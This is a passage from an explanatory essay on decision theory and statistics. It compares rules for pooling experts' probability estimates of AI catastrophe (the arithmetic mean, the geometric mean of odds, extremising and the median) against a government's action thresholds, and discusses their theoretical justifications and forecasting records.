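The same calculation works for real surveys that publish only a median and a mean. When AI researchers were asked the general extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so the choice between them matters for thresholds from 5% up to 16.2%. A government with a threshold of 2% would act on either figure, and one with a threshold of 20% would act on neither. When Grace and colleagues asked about "extremely bad" outcomes instead, the median was 5% and the mean was 9%, so the choice matters for fewer thresholds. For the AI safety leaders, the median was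 25% and the mean was 34%, so the choice matters only at thresholds higher than those in the other two cases.

The lowest- and highest-estimate rules are useless on the raw answers from AI researchers because those answers include both 0% and 100%. The lowest-estimate rule therefore never leads to action, and the highest-estimate rule leads to action at every threshold below 100%. Discarding the top and bottom 5% of answers doesn't change the lowest-estimate rule's verdict, because the middle 90% still starts at 0%. Anyone using either rule on a large survey has to decide first which answers are credible.

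The choice of rule matters little when estimates agree closely. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 language models the same question the researchers were asked. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%, so those two rules would give different verdicts only for a threshold between those figures. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 10% is right.

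## Why use the arithmetic mean when the number will guide a decision?

The government with a 2% threshold has two experts, who estimate the risk at 10% and 0.1%. It would act if it used the arithmetic mean of their estimates, which is 5.05%, but not if it used the geometric mean of odds, which gives 1.04%. The main argument for the arithmetic mean is that the government doesn't know which expert is right, and probability theory has a rule for that kind of uncertainty.

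### Not knowing which expert is right

Two bags each hold 1,000 balls. One contains 100 black balls and the other contains one. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag, then draws a ball from it at random. All 2,000 balls are equally likely to be drawn and 101 of them are black, so the probability of drawing a black ball is 5.05%. Over thousands of repetitions, about 5% of the balls drawn would be black.

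The argument treats the experts like the bags. Suppose the government believes that exactly one of n experts has judged the evidence correctly. Let wᵢ be the probability that it is expert i, and let pᵢ be that expert's estimate. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. By the law of total probability, the government's own probability of catastrophe is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is a weighted arithmetic mean. If the government has no reason to trust one expert more than another, every weight is 1/n and the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. The philosopher Adam Elga's "equal weight view", which Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, offers one basis for equal weights. It holds that someone who disagrees with an equally capable friend about the same evidence should think the two of them equally likely to be right.

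In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen explicitly assumes that one expert's probabilities are reliable and use all the available information, that the other experts have nothing useful to add, and that the estimates provide no evidence about which expert is reliable. Real panels rarely fit these assumptions exactly, so the strength of the argument depends on how closely they fit.

### Averaging the losses instead

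The government can reach the same decision without combining any probabilities. Its measure costs 1 and removes a quarter of the risk of a loss of 200, so it reduces the expected loss by 50 times the probability of catastrophe. If the worried expert is right, that reduction is 5, for a net gain of 4. If the sceptic is right, it is only 0.05, for a net loss of 0.95. The average of these two results is a net gain of 1.525.

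The arithmetic mean of 5.05% gives the same gain, since 50 × 0.0505 − 1 = 1.525. The two methods always give the same result here because expected loss is linear in probability, so each extra percentage point adds the same amount to it. With the geometric mean of odds, the measure appears to lose about 0.48.

With these figures, the higher estimate has so much influence because acting needlessly costs at most 1, while failing to act forgoes a gain of 4 if the worried expert is right. If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected loss prevented in the sceptic's case would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, a small change compared with the cost of 1.

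The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in an online exchange with Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who had recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling forecasts. In Ord's example, the choice is between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 500 or nothing. Two experts put the chance of winning the 500 at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth 25.25 with the arithmetic mean, which is more than the certain 10, but only about 5 with the geometric mean of odds. It breaks even at a probability of 10/500, or 2%, so the choice depends on a probability threshold, as the government's does, but with a prize instead of a disaster.

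Ord then lowered the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The gamble is still worth about 25 under the arithmetic mean, but under the geometric mean of odds it is now not worth taking even if the prize is 500,000. He thought this was crazy because, if one of two experts gives a 10% chance of winning that much, the gamble is worth taking however low the other expert's estimate is.

Sevilla accepted the arithmetic mean for combining models that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, but still leaned towards the geometric mean of odds for experts who have already taken everything into account. Another participant doubted that competent forecasters would ever disagree so widely, and said that someone willing to bet at extreme odds should get a lot of weight. Ord replied that scientists often report tiny probabilities from a calculation without allowing for the chance that the calculation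 is wrong. The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament show that even people with strong forecasting records can disagree this widely.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses the geometric mean of odds to put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same results is about 9.7%, so a government with a 2% threshold would act on the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean. Bates argues that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But the case for action can be strong even when the risk is probably below 3%. If there is an 80% chance that the risk is zero and a 20% chance that it is 30%, the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

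### Yearly estimates

Averaging probabilities gives the right answer only if what is at stake is proportional to the probability being averaged. Ord gave an example where it isn't, in which the value of a decision depends on how long an institution lasts, and two experts put its yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. The institution would last 10 years on average if the worried expert is right and 1,000 if the sceptic is, so its expected life is 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities, 5.05%, implies an expected life of only 19.8 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 96. In this case, Ord advised working out the result under each estimate and then averaging the results.

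The same problem arises if experts give yearly probabilities of an AI catastrophe. At 10% a year, a catastrophe within a century is almost certain. At 0.1% a year, its probability is 9.5%. The mean of these two century-long probabilities is about 55%, but averaging the yearly estimates first and assuming a 5.05% risk every year gives 99.4%. That assumption leaves out what the government would learn, since each year without a catastrophe makes the lower estimate more credible. After twenty such years, the weighted mean for the following year would fall to about 1.2%. A government should therefore average estimates that cover the whole period its decision affects.

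### Splitting a catastrophe into its causes

Another argument for the arithmetic mean is that it keeps the answers to related questions consistent. Suppose an AI catastrophe can happen either through AI taking over or through people misusing it, but not both. Two experts agree on the total probability but disagree about how likely each cause is.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
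| First expert | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 1.04% | 10% |

With the arithmetic mean, the combined estimates for the two causes add up to the combined estimate for catastrophe as a whole. With the geometric mean of odds, they add up to about 2.1%, although both experts put the total at 10%. A government that used the geometric mean of odds and had a threshold of 5% would act if it asked about catastrophe as a whole, but not if it asked about each cause and added the results.

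Mennen makes this objection with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Mennen argues against scaling the results up to 100%, because an event's probability would then depend on which other questions the experts were asked. In the table, scaling would give a total risk of about 2.3% if the government asked about the causes and 10% if it didn't.

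Some pooling rules always give the same answer whether you pool detailed opinions and then add up the details, or add them up first and then pool. The statistician Kevin McConway called this property marginalisation. It prevents an organiser from changing the panel's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain a theorem that McConway and, separately, János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved. If there are at least three possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that have this property and also keep the panel's opinion unchanged when everyone agrees.

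This consistency holds only if each expert keeps the same weight on every question. Suppose the government gives the first expert 80% of the weight on takeover and the second expert 80% of the weight on misuse, because those are their specialities. The combined estimate is then 7.94% for each cause and 15.9% in total, which is higher than either expert's own total.

The table also gives a reason to doubt the arithmetic mean. The experts agree on 10%, but each thinks the other's main danger is negligible. If each has found a real danger that the other overlooked, the total should be nearer 20%. If each has good grounds for dismissing the other's danger, it should be nearer 0.2%. Dietrich and List make a similar point about "snow or wind": its pooled probability arguably should depend on what people think about snow and wind separately. They conclude that the arithmetic mean can be justified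 as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as the best use of the evidence behind them.

Averaging can also make two events look related even if every expert considers them unrelated. This is reasonable for a government unsure which expert to trust. If a sceptic and a pessimist both think two safeguards would fail independently, the failure of one still makes the pessimist more likely to be right, and so makes the other safeguard look less reliable.

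### When everyone agrees for incompatible reasons

Economists have derived the same formula from a principle about collective choice. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, consider a society whose members differ in both beliefs and values. It seems natural to require that society prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Economists had already shown that, unless one person dictates the result, a society generally can't meet this requirement while also averaging its members' beliefs and values.

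Gilboa and colleagues reject the requirement with the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. A man will prefer to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. If both men put their own chance at 85%, each expects a gain of 0.1, so both prefer to fight. But they can't both be right, and whoever wins, the values of the two men's outcomes add up to −4. Mongin (2016), in a paper written in 1997, called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

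The later *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) distinguishes beliefs from tastes. Tastes can't be wrong, but if two people's beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore counts unanimous agreement only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. No single set of beliefs could justify the duel, because the two men's chances of winning would have to add up to more than 100%.

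The 2004 paper instead limits the requirement to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each possible result. If every member is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. The theorem shows that society meets this requirement exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with weights adding up to 1, and its values are a weighted sum of their values.

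The first step of the proof gives some idea of why beliefs must combine this way. Suppose every member gives an event a 50% chance, but society gives it 60%. Suppose also that society prefers outcome A to outcome B. One option delivers A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, and a second option does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the two options, but society prefers the first, which breaks the rule. Society must therefore give the event a 50% chance whenever all its members do. The rest of the proof extends this to a formula for every event.

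The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so one person can receive all the weight, and some weights can even be negative unless society accepts further conditions. It therefore supports averaging in general, but not equal weights in particular. Later economists extended the approach to people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) recounts that, under a related condition, every probability in society's range must be a weighted average of probabilities that its members hold.

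The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1968 that averaging both beliefs and values can also overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose one adviser gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and values the loss at 30, while another gives it a 0.1% chance and values the loss at 3,000. By either adviser's estimates, a measure that removes a quarter of the risk prevents an expected loss of 0.75, so both would reject it if it cost 1. But averaging the probabilities and the losses separately gives a 5.05% chance of a loss of 1,515, so the measure's expected benefit is about 19 and the panel would adopt it.

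Raiffa thought it correct to follow the averages in such cases. Here, that is defensible only if the advisers predict the same disaster but differ in how much they care about it. If they expect disasters of different sizes, the size of the loss is part of each adviser's prediction. The government should then average their expected benefits, which gives 0.75, and reject the measure.

### Rival hypotheses or separate evidence

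People can also agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to the restricted condition because it would require society to follow them even then.

Ord gave a simple example of the problem in his exchange with Sevilla. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. Anyone who sees both estimates therefore knows that C has the king and will win, but every kind of average of the two estimates gives 50%.

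Mennen gives a less artificial case. Suppose an event starts with a 50% probability, and two experts then gather independent evidence that leads each of them to 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine, and the probability should be 10%. If the starting probability was instead 10% and both experts moved up to 25%, each multiplied the odds by three, and the combined probability should be 50%. The same two estimates can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on where the experts started.

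A general method for such cases, which Koliander (2022) surveys under the name supra-Bayesian, treats the experts' estimates as observations. The decision-maker starts with some odds of catastrophe and updates them:

new odds = old odds × P(these estimates | catastrophe) / P(these estimates | no catastrophe)

The formula is correct whether the experts are rival hypotheses or sources of separate evidence. But to use it, a government would need to know how likely its experts were to give these estimates if catastrophe were coming and if it weren't, and for AI it has no record from which to learn this.

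Estimates from experts on AI risk seem more like rival hypotheses than reports from witnesses with separate evidence. Most of the relevant evidence is public, and the participants in the 2022 tournament shared their arguments for months without converging. Some people do have private information, such as employees who have seen unreleased systems, and the arithmetic mean may be a poor way to combine their estimates. The assumption that exactly one expert is right is also too strong, since they could all be wrong. The government can allow for that by adding its own estimate to the formula, weighted by the chance that none of the experts is right. Sevilla also defended geometric pooling by citing its consistency under new evidence and its forecasting record, which the total-probability argument doesn't address.

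### One very high estimate

If one member of a panel of n says 100%, the arithmetic mean is at least 1/n, even if everyone else says 0%. On a panel of ten, one person can therefore keep the mean at 10% or more. One person who says 0% can likewise keep it at or below 90%, but few thresholds are that high. With the low thresholds common in debates about AI, the arithmetic mean gives individual worriers much more power than individual sceptics.

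Each person's answer affects the mean less as the panel grows, but a small group can still push the mean over a threshold. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 5% of respondents who answered 70% or more contributed at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean, so the mean would have exceeded a 2% threshold even if everyone else had answered 0%.

In the discussion of Mennen's article, a reader illustrated the danger with a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied with an example in which the estimates are the same but the tenth person is the one to believe. The ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine say 1 in 100 million, based on the length of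 the sequence. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that these examples call for different weights rather than a different formula. The person who is wrong about the lottery should get almost no weight, and the person who looked up the virus should get nearly all of it. Likewise, if a sceptic says one in a million because of information nobody else has, the government should give the sceptic more weight, which will lower the mean.

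Weights also show what a decision-maker has to believe in order to refuse to act. Call the higher of two estimates h, the lower one l and the threshold t. The weighted mean exceeds the threshold when the weight on the higher estimate is above

(t − l)/(h − l)

If two experts estimate 10% and 0.1% and the threshold is 2%, the weighted arithmetic mean reaches the threshold when the worried expert gets about 19% of the weight. A government that refuses to act must think that expert has less than about a one in five chance of being right. The geometric mean of odds gives the same figure as an arithmetic mean with only 9.5% of the weight on the worried expert. It is hard to see why a government that considers the two experts equally credible should decide as if that weight were right.

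The lower the threshold, the less weight a high estimate needs to meet it. If one expert says 60% and the rest say practically zero, a 2% threshold is met unless that expert's weight in the average is below about 3.3%. At Growiec and Prettner's baseline threshold of 0.28%, the weight would have to be below about 0.5%. Few governments could justify giving so little weight to an expert they chose to consult.

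But a government can also choose weights to get any answer it wants between the lowest and highest estimates. The reply therefore answers the 1/n objection only if the weights have an independent justification, such as the experts' past accuracy. Weighting doesn't help when experts have separate evidence, because a weighted mean can't fall outside the range of the estimates. No weights can turn two estimates of 25% into the 10% that Mennen's example requires. In *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* (1991), Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera derive the best way to pool opinions based on independent data, and separately look for the best weights in an arithmetic mean when the data are related.

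## Why use the geometric mean of odds, and has it predicted better?

For the two experts at 10% and 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%, so the government with a 2% threshold does not act. Ord's gamble suggests this is the wrong number for weighing expected losses. Sevilla recommended the rule in 2021 partly because of how it treats very low estimates and new evidence, but mostly because of its forecasting record.

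### The scale on which evidence adds up

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds of catastrophe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if it isn't. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

In base-10 logarithms, odds of 1 to 10 become −1 and odds of 1 to 1,000 become −3. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 adds 1 to anyone's log-odds. In percentages, the same evidence raises one person's estimate from 0.1% to about 1% and another's from 10% to about 53%.

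The two experts' log-odds are about −0.95 and −3.00. Their average is −1.98, which converts back to 1.04%. This is halfway between the two estimates in terms of evidence, because a likelihood ratio of about 10.5 would move someone from 1.04% up to 10%, and equally strong evidence the other way would move them down to 0.1%.

Sevilla illustrates why this matters with an outsider who estimates 10% and an insider with privileged information who estimates 0.1%. If stronger evidence led the insider to estimate 0.01% instead, the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.33%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 5%. Mennen objected that the example assumes the insider knows more, in which case neither rule should give the two estimates equal weight. Sevilla thought the example worked just as well for equally knowledgeable experts, because an average that is barely affected by an extreme estimate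 discards information.

Whether extreme estimates carry more information depends on where people start. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same stream of news about an event that begins at 50%, each stopping at a random moment. Nobody knows who followed the news longest, but the more extreme forecasts tend to come from those who did, and averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. In Mennen's own example, by contrast, the expert with the less extreme estimate seems to be better informed. One expert gives every possible sequence of the next 20 coin tosses the same chance, about one in a million, while the better-informed expert gives one particular sequence 10%.

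With AI, people disagree even about which probability to start from. Those who start from the rarity of extinctions will think an estimate of 10% needs explaining, while those who think humanity has about even odds of surviving the creation of a more capable successor will think the same of 0.1%.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose new evidence arrives and all the experts agree on its likelihood ratio. The government can update its combined estimate, or ask each expert to update and then combine the answers again. A pooling method is externally Bayesian if both routes give the same result. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) traces the study of this property to Madansky in 1964. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) credits Christian Genest with showing in 1984 that geometric pooling has the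 property. It describes geometric pooling as the most natural method that does, though not the only one.

Take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, such as an alarming result from a safety test.

| | Worried expert | Sceptic | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| Experts update, then the government pools | 52.6% | 0.99% | 26.8% | 9.5% |
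| Government pools, then updates | – | – | 34.7% | 9.5% |

The geometric mean of odds gives 9.5% whether the experts update their estimates before pooling or the government updates the pooled figure. If both experts multiply their odds by 10, the product of their odds rises by a factor of 100 and its square root, the geometric mean, by a factor of 10. With the arithmetic mean, a government with a 30% threshold would act if it updated the pooled figure but not if it pooled the experts' updated estimates.

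The discrepancy is much smaller at low probabilities, where odds and probabilities are almost the same. If reassuring evidence divided the odds by three, updating each estimate before averaging would give an arithmetic mean of 1.80%, and averaging first would give 1.74%. For thresholds of a few percent, the discrepancy therefore rarely affects the decision unless the evidence is strong enough to make someone's estimate large.

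Mennen also argued that external Bayesianity is a defect in a rule that always gives experts equal weight, because new evidence shows who predicted it better. Suppose the alarming test result had a 50% chance of occurring if catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The worried expert would have given that result a probability of 9.5%, and the sceptic about 5.0%. If the government started with equal weights, it should now give the worried expert 65% of the weight and the sceptic 35%. The weighted mean of their updated estimates is 34.7%, exactly what the government gets if it pools their original estimates and then updates. The arithmetic mean therefore handles evidence consistently as long as the weights change too.

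*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) extends the case for geometric pooling from beliefs to decisions, using a new version of the duel between two gentlemen, A and B. A thinks there is an 85% chance that he is the stronger man, a 5% chance that B is, and a 10% chance that B has a better weapon and would win with it. B gives the same three possibilities probabilities of 15%, 15% and 70%. By the average of the two men's values, a duel is worth fighting if A's chance of winning is above 80%.

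Both men then learn that B has no superior weapon. If they had already averaged their probabilities arithmetically and now update the average, A's chance of winning is 83% and the duel goes ahead. If they update separately and then average, it is 72% and they call the duel off. Geometric pooling gives just over 80% in either order.

Dietrich proves that a group can avoid such reversals only by averaging its members' values arithmetically and their beliefs geometrically, possibly with unequal weights. The proof assumes that small changes in members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump, and that if members with identical beliefs are all indifferent between two options, the group is too. Averaging beliefs arithmetically doesn't prevent reversals even if the weights depend on members' current opinions. Mennen's repair works because its weights also depend on members' earlier opinions,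 which show how well each member predicted the evidence.

The theorem doesn't cover a yes-or-no question, because when the only possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the arithmetic mean also meets Dietrich's conditions. In his model, group members learn by ruling possibilities out, and ruling out one of two leaves everyone certain of the other.

Dietrich also responds to the argument that arithmetic averaging keeps answers consistent when a question is split into parts, such as takeover and misuse. People who start to consider finer possibilities usually revise their old estimates too, so their average will change whichever averaging rule the group uses.

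Neither theorem shows that 1.04% is the right probability for someone who has just heard 10% and 0.1%. The supra-Bayesian method, which treats the experts' estimates as observations, leads to geometric pooling only under conditions that Baccelli and Stewart themselves call restrictive in *Support for geometric pooling*. Tammet and colleagues find that the rule is exactly right when two reports repeat the same evidence. But two people who start with the same prior probability and interpret the same evidence correctly would give the same number, so this result has little bearing on experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold.

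### The forecasting record

Sevilla relied most on *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which tested a new rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The rule takes the geometric mean of odds and then extremises it, which means pushing the combined forecast further from 50%. It beat several widely used alternatives. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, it beat the mean and the median on the Brier score, even though the real forecasts didn't follow the distribution assumed in its derivation. Sevilla reports that the geometric mean of odds also beat the mean and the median without extremising.

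The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

After Sevilla published his recommendation, a reader who posts as Simon M tested it on about 850 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The typical question had 78 forecasters. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, extended the comparison to 899 questions. These are the results when every forecaster counts equally:

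| Rule | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.126 | 0.391 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremised | 0.127 | 0.399 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Always 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The last row shows the score for giving every question a probability of 36%, the share of questions whose answer turned out to be yes.

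The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean on both measures, but its Brier score was only about 6% better. Most of that advantage disappears once both rules are extremised, as Mennen had expected. The geometric mean of odds tends to give more extreme answers than the arithmetic mean, and Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident, so any rule that pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 1 would have done well. A small lead remains, especially in log loss, although Sevilla chose the extremising factors using the same questions used to score the rules. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the formula. It lowered the arithmetic mean's Brier score to 0.122, better than that of the equally weighted geometric mean of odds.

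Metaculus forecasters have become better calibrated since then, meaning events now happen about as often as they predict. One of Simon M's later comparisons gave recent forecasts more weight. On its latest 330 questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.090, compared with 0.094 for the arithmetic mean.

Other tests found no clear winner, or found that a different rule did better. In *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978), Seaver had ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, answer 100 two-choice general-knowledge questions. On Seaver's version of the quadratic score, where higher is better, the arithmetic mean scored 0.562 and the geometric mean 0.570 before the members communicated. Afterwards, the arithmetic mean scored 0.577 and the geometric mean 0.557. Neither the choice between these two rules nor communication had a statistically significant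 overall effect.

*How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, by Reeves and Pennock, studied an online contest in which thousands of participants forecast American football games. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities predicted better than every power mean of the odds, a family of averages that includes the geometric mean. Averaging odds seemed to work better only when Reeves and Pennock could identify the best forecasters in advance and average those alone.

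*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines repeated forecasts by an AI system and finds that averaging log-odds doesn't consistently beat averaging probabilities. It does report a practical advantage when runs fail. The system records a failed run as 50%, which has log-odds of zero. If one run in five fails and the others give 95%, the arithmetic mean drops by about 9 percentage points, while the average of log-odds, converted back to a probability, drops by about 4. This would matter for a panel on AI catastrophe only if members who had no idea entered 50%.

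### Extremising

Extremising a forecast means multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. The usual justification is that panel members hold different information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives the example of forecasters who draw on different parts of articles about an election. Each has only some of the evidence, so each stays closer to 50% than someone who had all of it.

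The right factor depends on how much of the evidence is separate. If n people start at 50% and then find entirely separate evidence, their log-odds should be added, which is the same as multiplying their average log-odds by n. If they all have the same evidence, the factor should be 1.

The panel's five estimates range from 0.05% to 60%, and pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 3.3%. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.5 reduces this to about 0.6%, so a government with a 1% threshold would no longer act. Any factor above about 1.37 brings the estimate below 1%. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best factor in the geopolitical study lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Applied to this panel, the lower figure gives 2.0% and the higher gives about one in 535,000.

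Sevilla warned that choosing an extremising factor with hindsight can exaggerate its benefits. On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 worsened the log loss of the equally weighted forecasts, while 1.5 improved it. Simon M advised against extremising future Metaculus forecasts, since the underconfidence that it corrects had mostly gone.

In a second paper, Neyman and Roughgarden instead derived an extremising factor from theory. The factor approaches 1.73 for large panels, and it gives the best guarantee against unfavourable cases if each additional forecast adds less information than the one before. Sevilla later recommended it tentatively, but Neyman cautioned that the factor should ultimately come from data. Neyman also suspected that forecasts need less extremising when experts agree closely, because those experts probably share more of their information.

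Experts on AI risk share much of their evidence and have heard many of the same arguments. If they still disagree about that evidence, their disagreement is no reason to extremise.

Seaver's experiment shows that multiplying a group's odds together, as if all the members' evidence were separate, can go wrong. With four members, this method scored 0.495 before they communicated and 0.449 afterwards. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.5.

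Extremising also needs a baseline. The usual version pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it always makes a small risk smaller. But suppose the five experts had all started at 1%, and evidence had raised their pooled estimate to 3.3%. If they held separate evidence, the correction should raise the estimate further. Extremising from 1% by the same factor of 1.5 gives 6.0%, about ten times the result of extremising from 50%. On Metaculus, Sevilla got the best scores by using the actual share of questions that resolved yes as the baseline, which forecasters could not have known in advance. No such share exists for AI catastrophe, so a government that extremised a panel's estimate would have no record to guide its choice of the correction's size or direction.

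### The link between scores and averages

Neyman and Roughgarden's first paper shows that each average fits a particular proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The quadratic rule, on which the Brier score is based, leads to the arithmetic mean, and the logarithmic rule leads to the geometric mean of odds.

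To see the connection, imagine that you have to give a single forecast but know only what the experts think. You could pick an expert at random and repeat that person's estimate. Neyman and Roughgarden look for the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over this strategy, whatever happens. For the experts at 10% and 0.1%, the log losses are:

| Forecast | If catastrophe happens | If it doesn't |
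|---|---|---|
| Random expert, on average | 4.605 | 0.053 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.04% | 4.562 | 0.010 |
| Arithmetic mean, 5.05% | 2.986 | 0.052 |

The geometric mean of odds improves on a random expert's score by 0.043 whether or not catastrophe happens, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. The arithmetic mean improves the score by about 1.6 if catastrophe happens but by only 0.001 if it doesn't. A forecaster who wants a guarantee should therefore prefer the geometric mean's 1.04%. A government with a 2% threshold has less reason to prefer it, because it considers a missed chance to prevent catastrophe about fifty times as bad as a needless precaution.

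Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment. Choosing the logarithmic rule means treating 1% and 0.1% as very different, while choosing the quadratic rule means treating them as nearly the same. Neyman has said that this judgment should also guide the choice of average, but doesn't think people should simply match the average to the rule used to score them, since geometric pooling did better on Metaculus under both rules.

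### Does the record apply to catastrophe?

Most of the questions in these tests didn't involve rare events or extreme probabilities. Seaver's questions had two possible answers, football games are often close, and more than a third of the Metaculus questions resolved as yes. Simon M's program handled only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so his comparison couldn't include a forecast as low as the sceptical expert's 0.1%.

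When Sevilla simulated panels of ten, the two averages typically differed by at most 3 percentage points if individual estimates lay between 10% and 90%. For the panel of five, they differ by almost 14 points.

Even a test on rare events could miss an important error if it relied on average scores. Suppose the true probability is 1% and a rule gives 0.1%. Its expected Brier score is 0.00008 worse than that of a correct forecast, about a hundredth of the gap between the two averages on Metaculus. Log loss is more sensitive, but the expected difference is 0.014, about half the gap on Metaculus.

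Counting how many events occur would be more informative. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none happened. If each had a 0.1% chance, that figure would be 74%. Several hundred rare-event questions could show whether a rule's low figures are too low. The test would be relevant to AI only if the panels were as divided as the experts on AI are, with some members near zero and others above 10%.

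The geometric mean of odds also gives great influence to anyone who puts the risk at one in a million, even though nobody gets feedback on extinction estimates as Metaculus forecasters do on everyday questions.

Sevilla's later advice kept the geometric mean of odds as the default, but when a panel includes badly calibrated outliers, he suggests removing them or using a method less affected by them, such as the median. With AI catastrophe, nobody can tell from past results whether the outliers are badly calibrated. The geometric mean of odds has predicted modestly better on everyday questions, but that record can't settle whether a government should use 5.05% or 1.04%.

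### What to do with zeros

A single answer of 0% reduces the geometric mean of odds to zero. This makes sense under Dietrich's assumptions, because they imply that people rule out a possibility only when they have conclusive evidence against it. If one member of the group knows that a catastrophe is impossible, the others should also give it a probability of zero.

Survey respondents who type 0% rarely have such proof, so analysts replace their zeros with a small positive number, a step known as clipping. How much the choice of number matters depends on how many people answered zero. Suppose a share z of the panel answers zero and the analyst replaces each zero with a small probability c, whose odds are almost equal to c. The pooled odds are then

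O ≈ c^z × (a part that depends only on the other answers)

Dividing c by k therefore divides the pooled odds by about k^z. The table shows the effect of lowering c from one in 10,000.

| Share answering zero | Pooled odds divided by, if c is one in a million | Pooled odds divided by, if c is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 10 |

Only the share of zeros matters, not the size of the panel. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least 5% of respondents answered zero.

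Suppose a tenth of a panel answers zero, and the analyst replaces each zero with one in 10,000, which gives a pooled estimate of 3%. Replacing each zero with one in a billion instead would lower the estimate to 0.97%. A government with a 1% threshold would act on the first estimate but not the second, although no expert has changed an answer. An analyst who uses the geometric mean of odds should therefore fix the replacement value before seeing the results, or publish the estimate for several values.

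## What does the median protect against, and what does it hide?

An analyst who takes the median does not need to replace zeros. If the threshold is 2%, someone who answers 0% affects the verdict as much as someone who answers 1.9%, because comparing a median with a threshold amounts to a vote on whether the risk is above it.

### A vote on whether the threshold is met

When a panel has an odd number of members, the median of their estimates exceeds the threshold exactly when most of the panel puts the probability above it. If the n = 2k + 1 estimates are listed from lowest to highest, the median is estimate number k + 1. If the median exceeds the threshold, so do the k estimates after it, and those k + 1 people are a majority. If the median doesn't exceed the threshold, neither do the k estimates before it, so at most k people are above the threshold.

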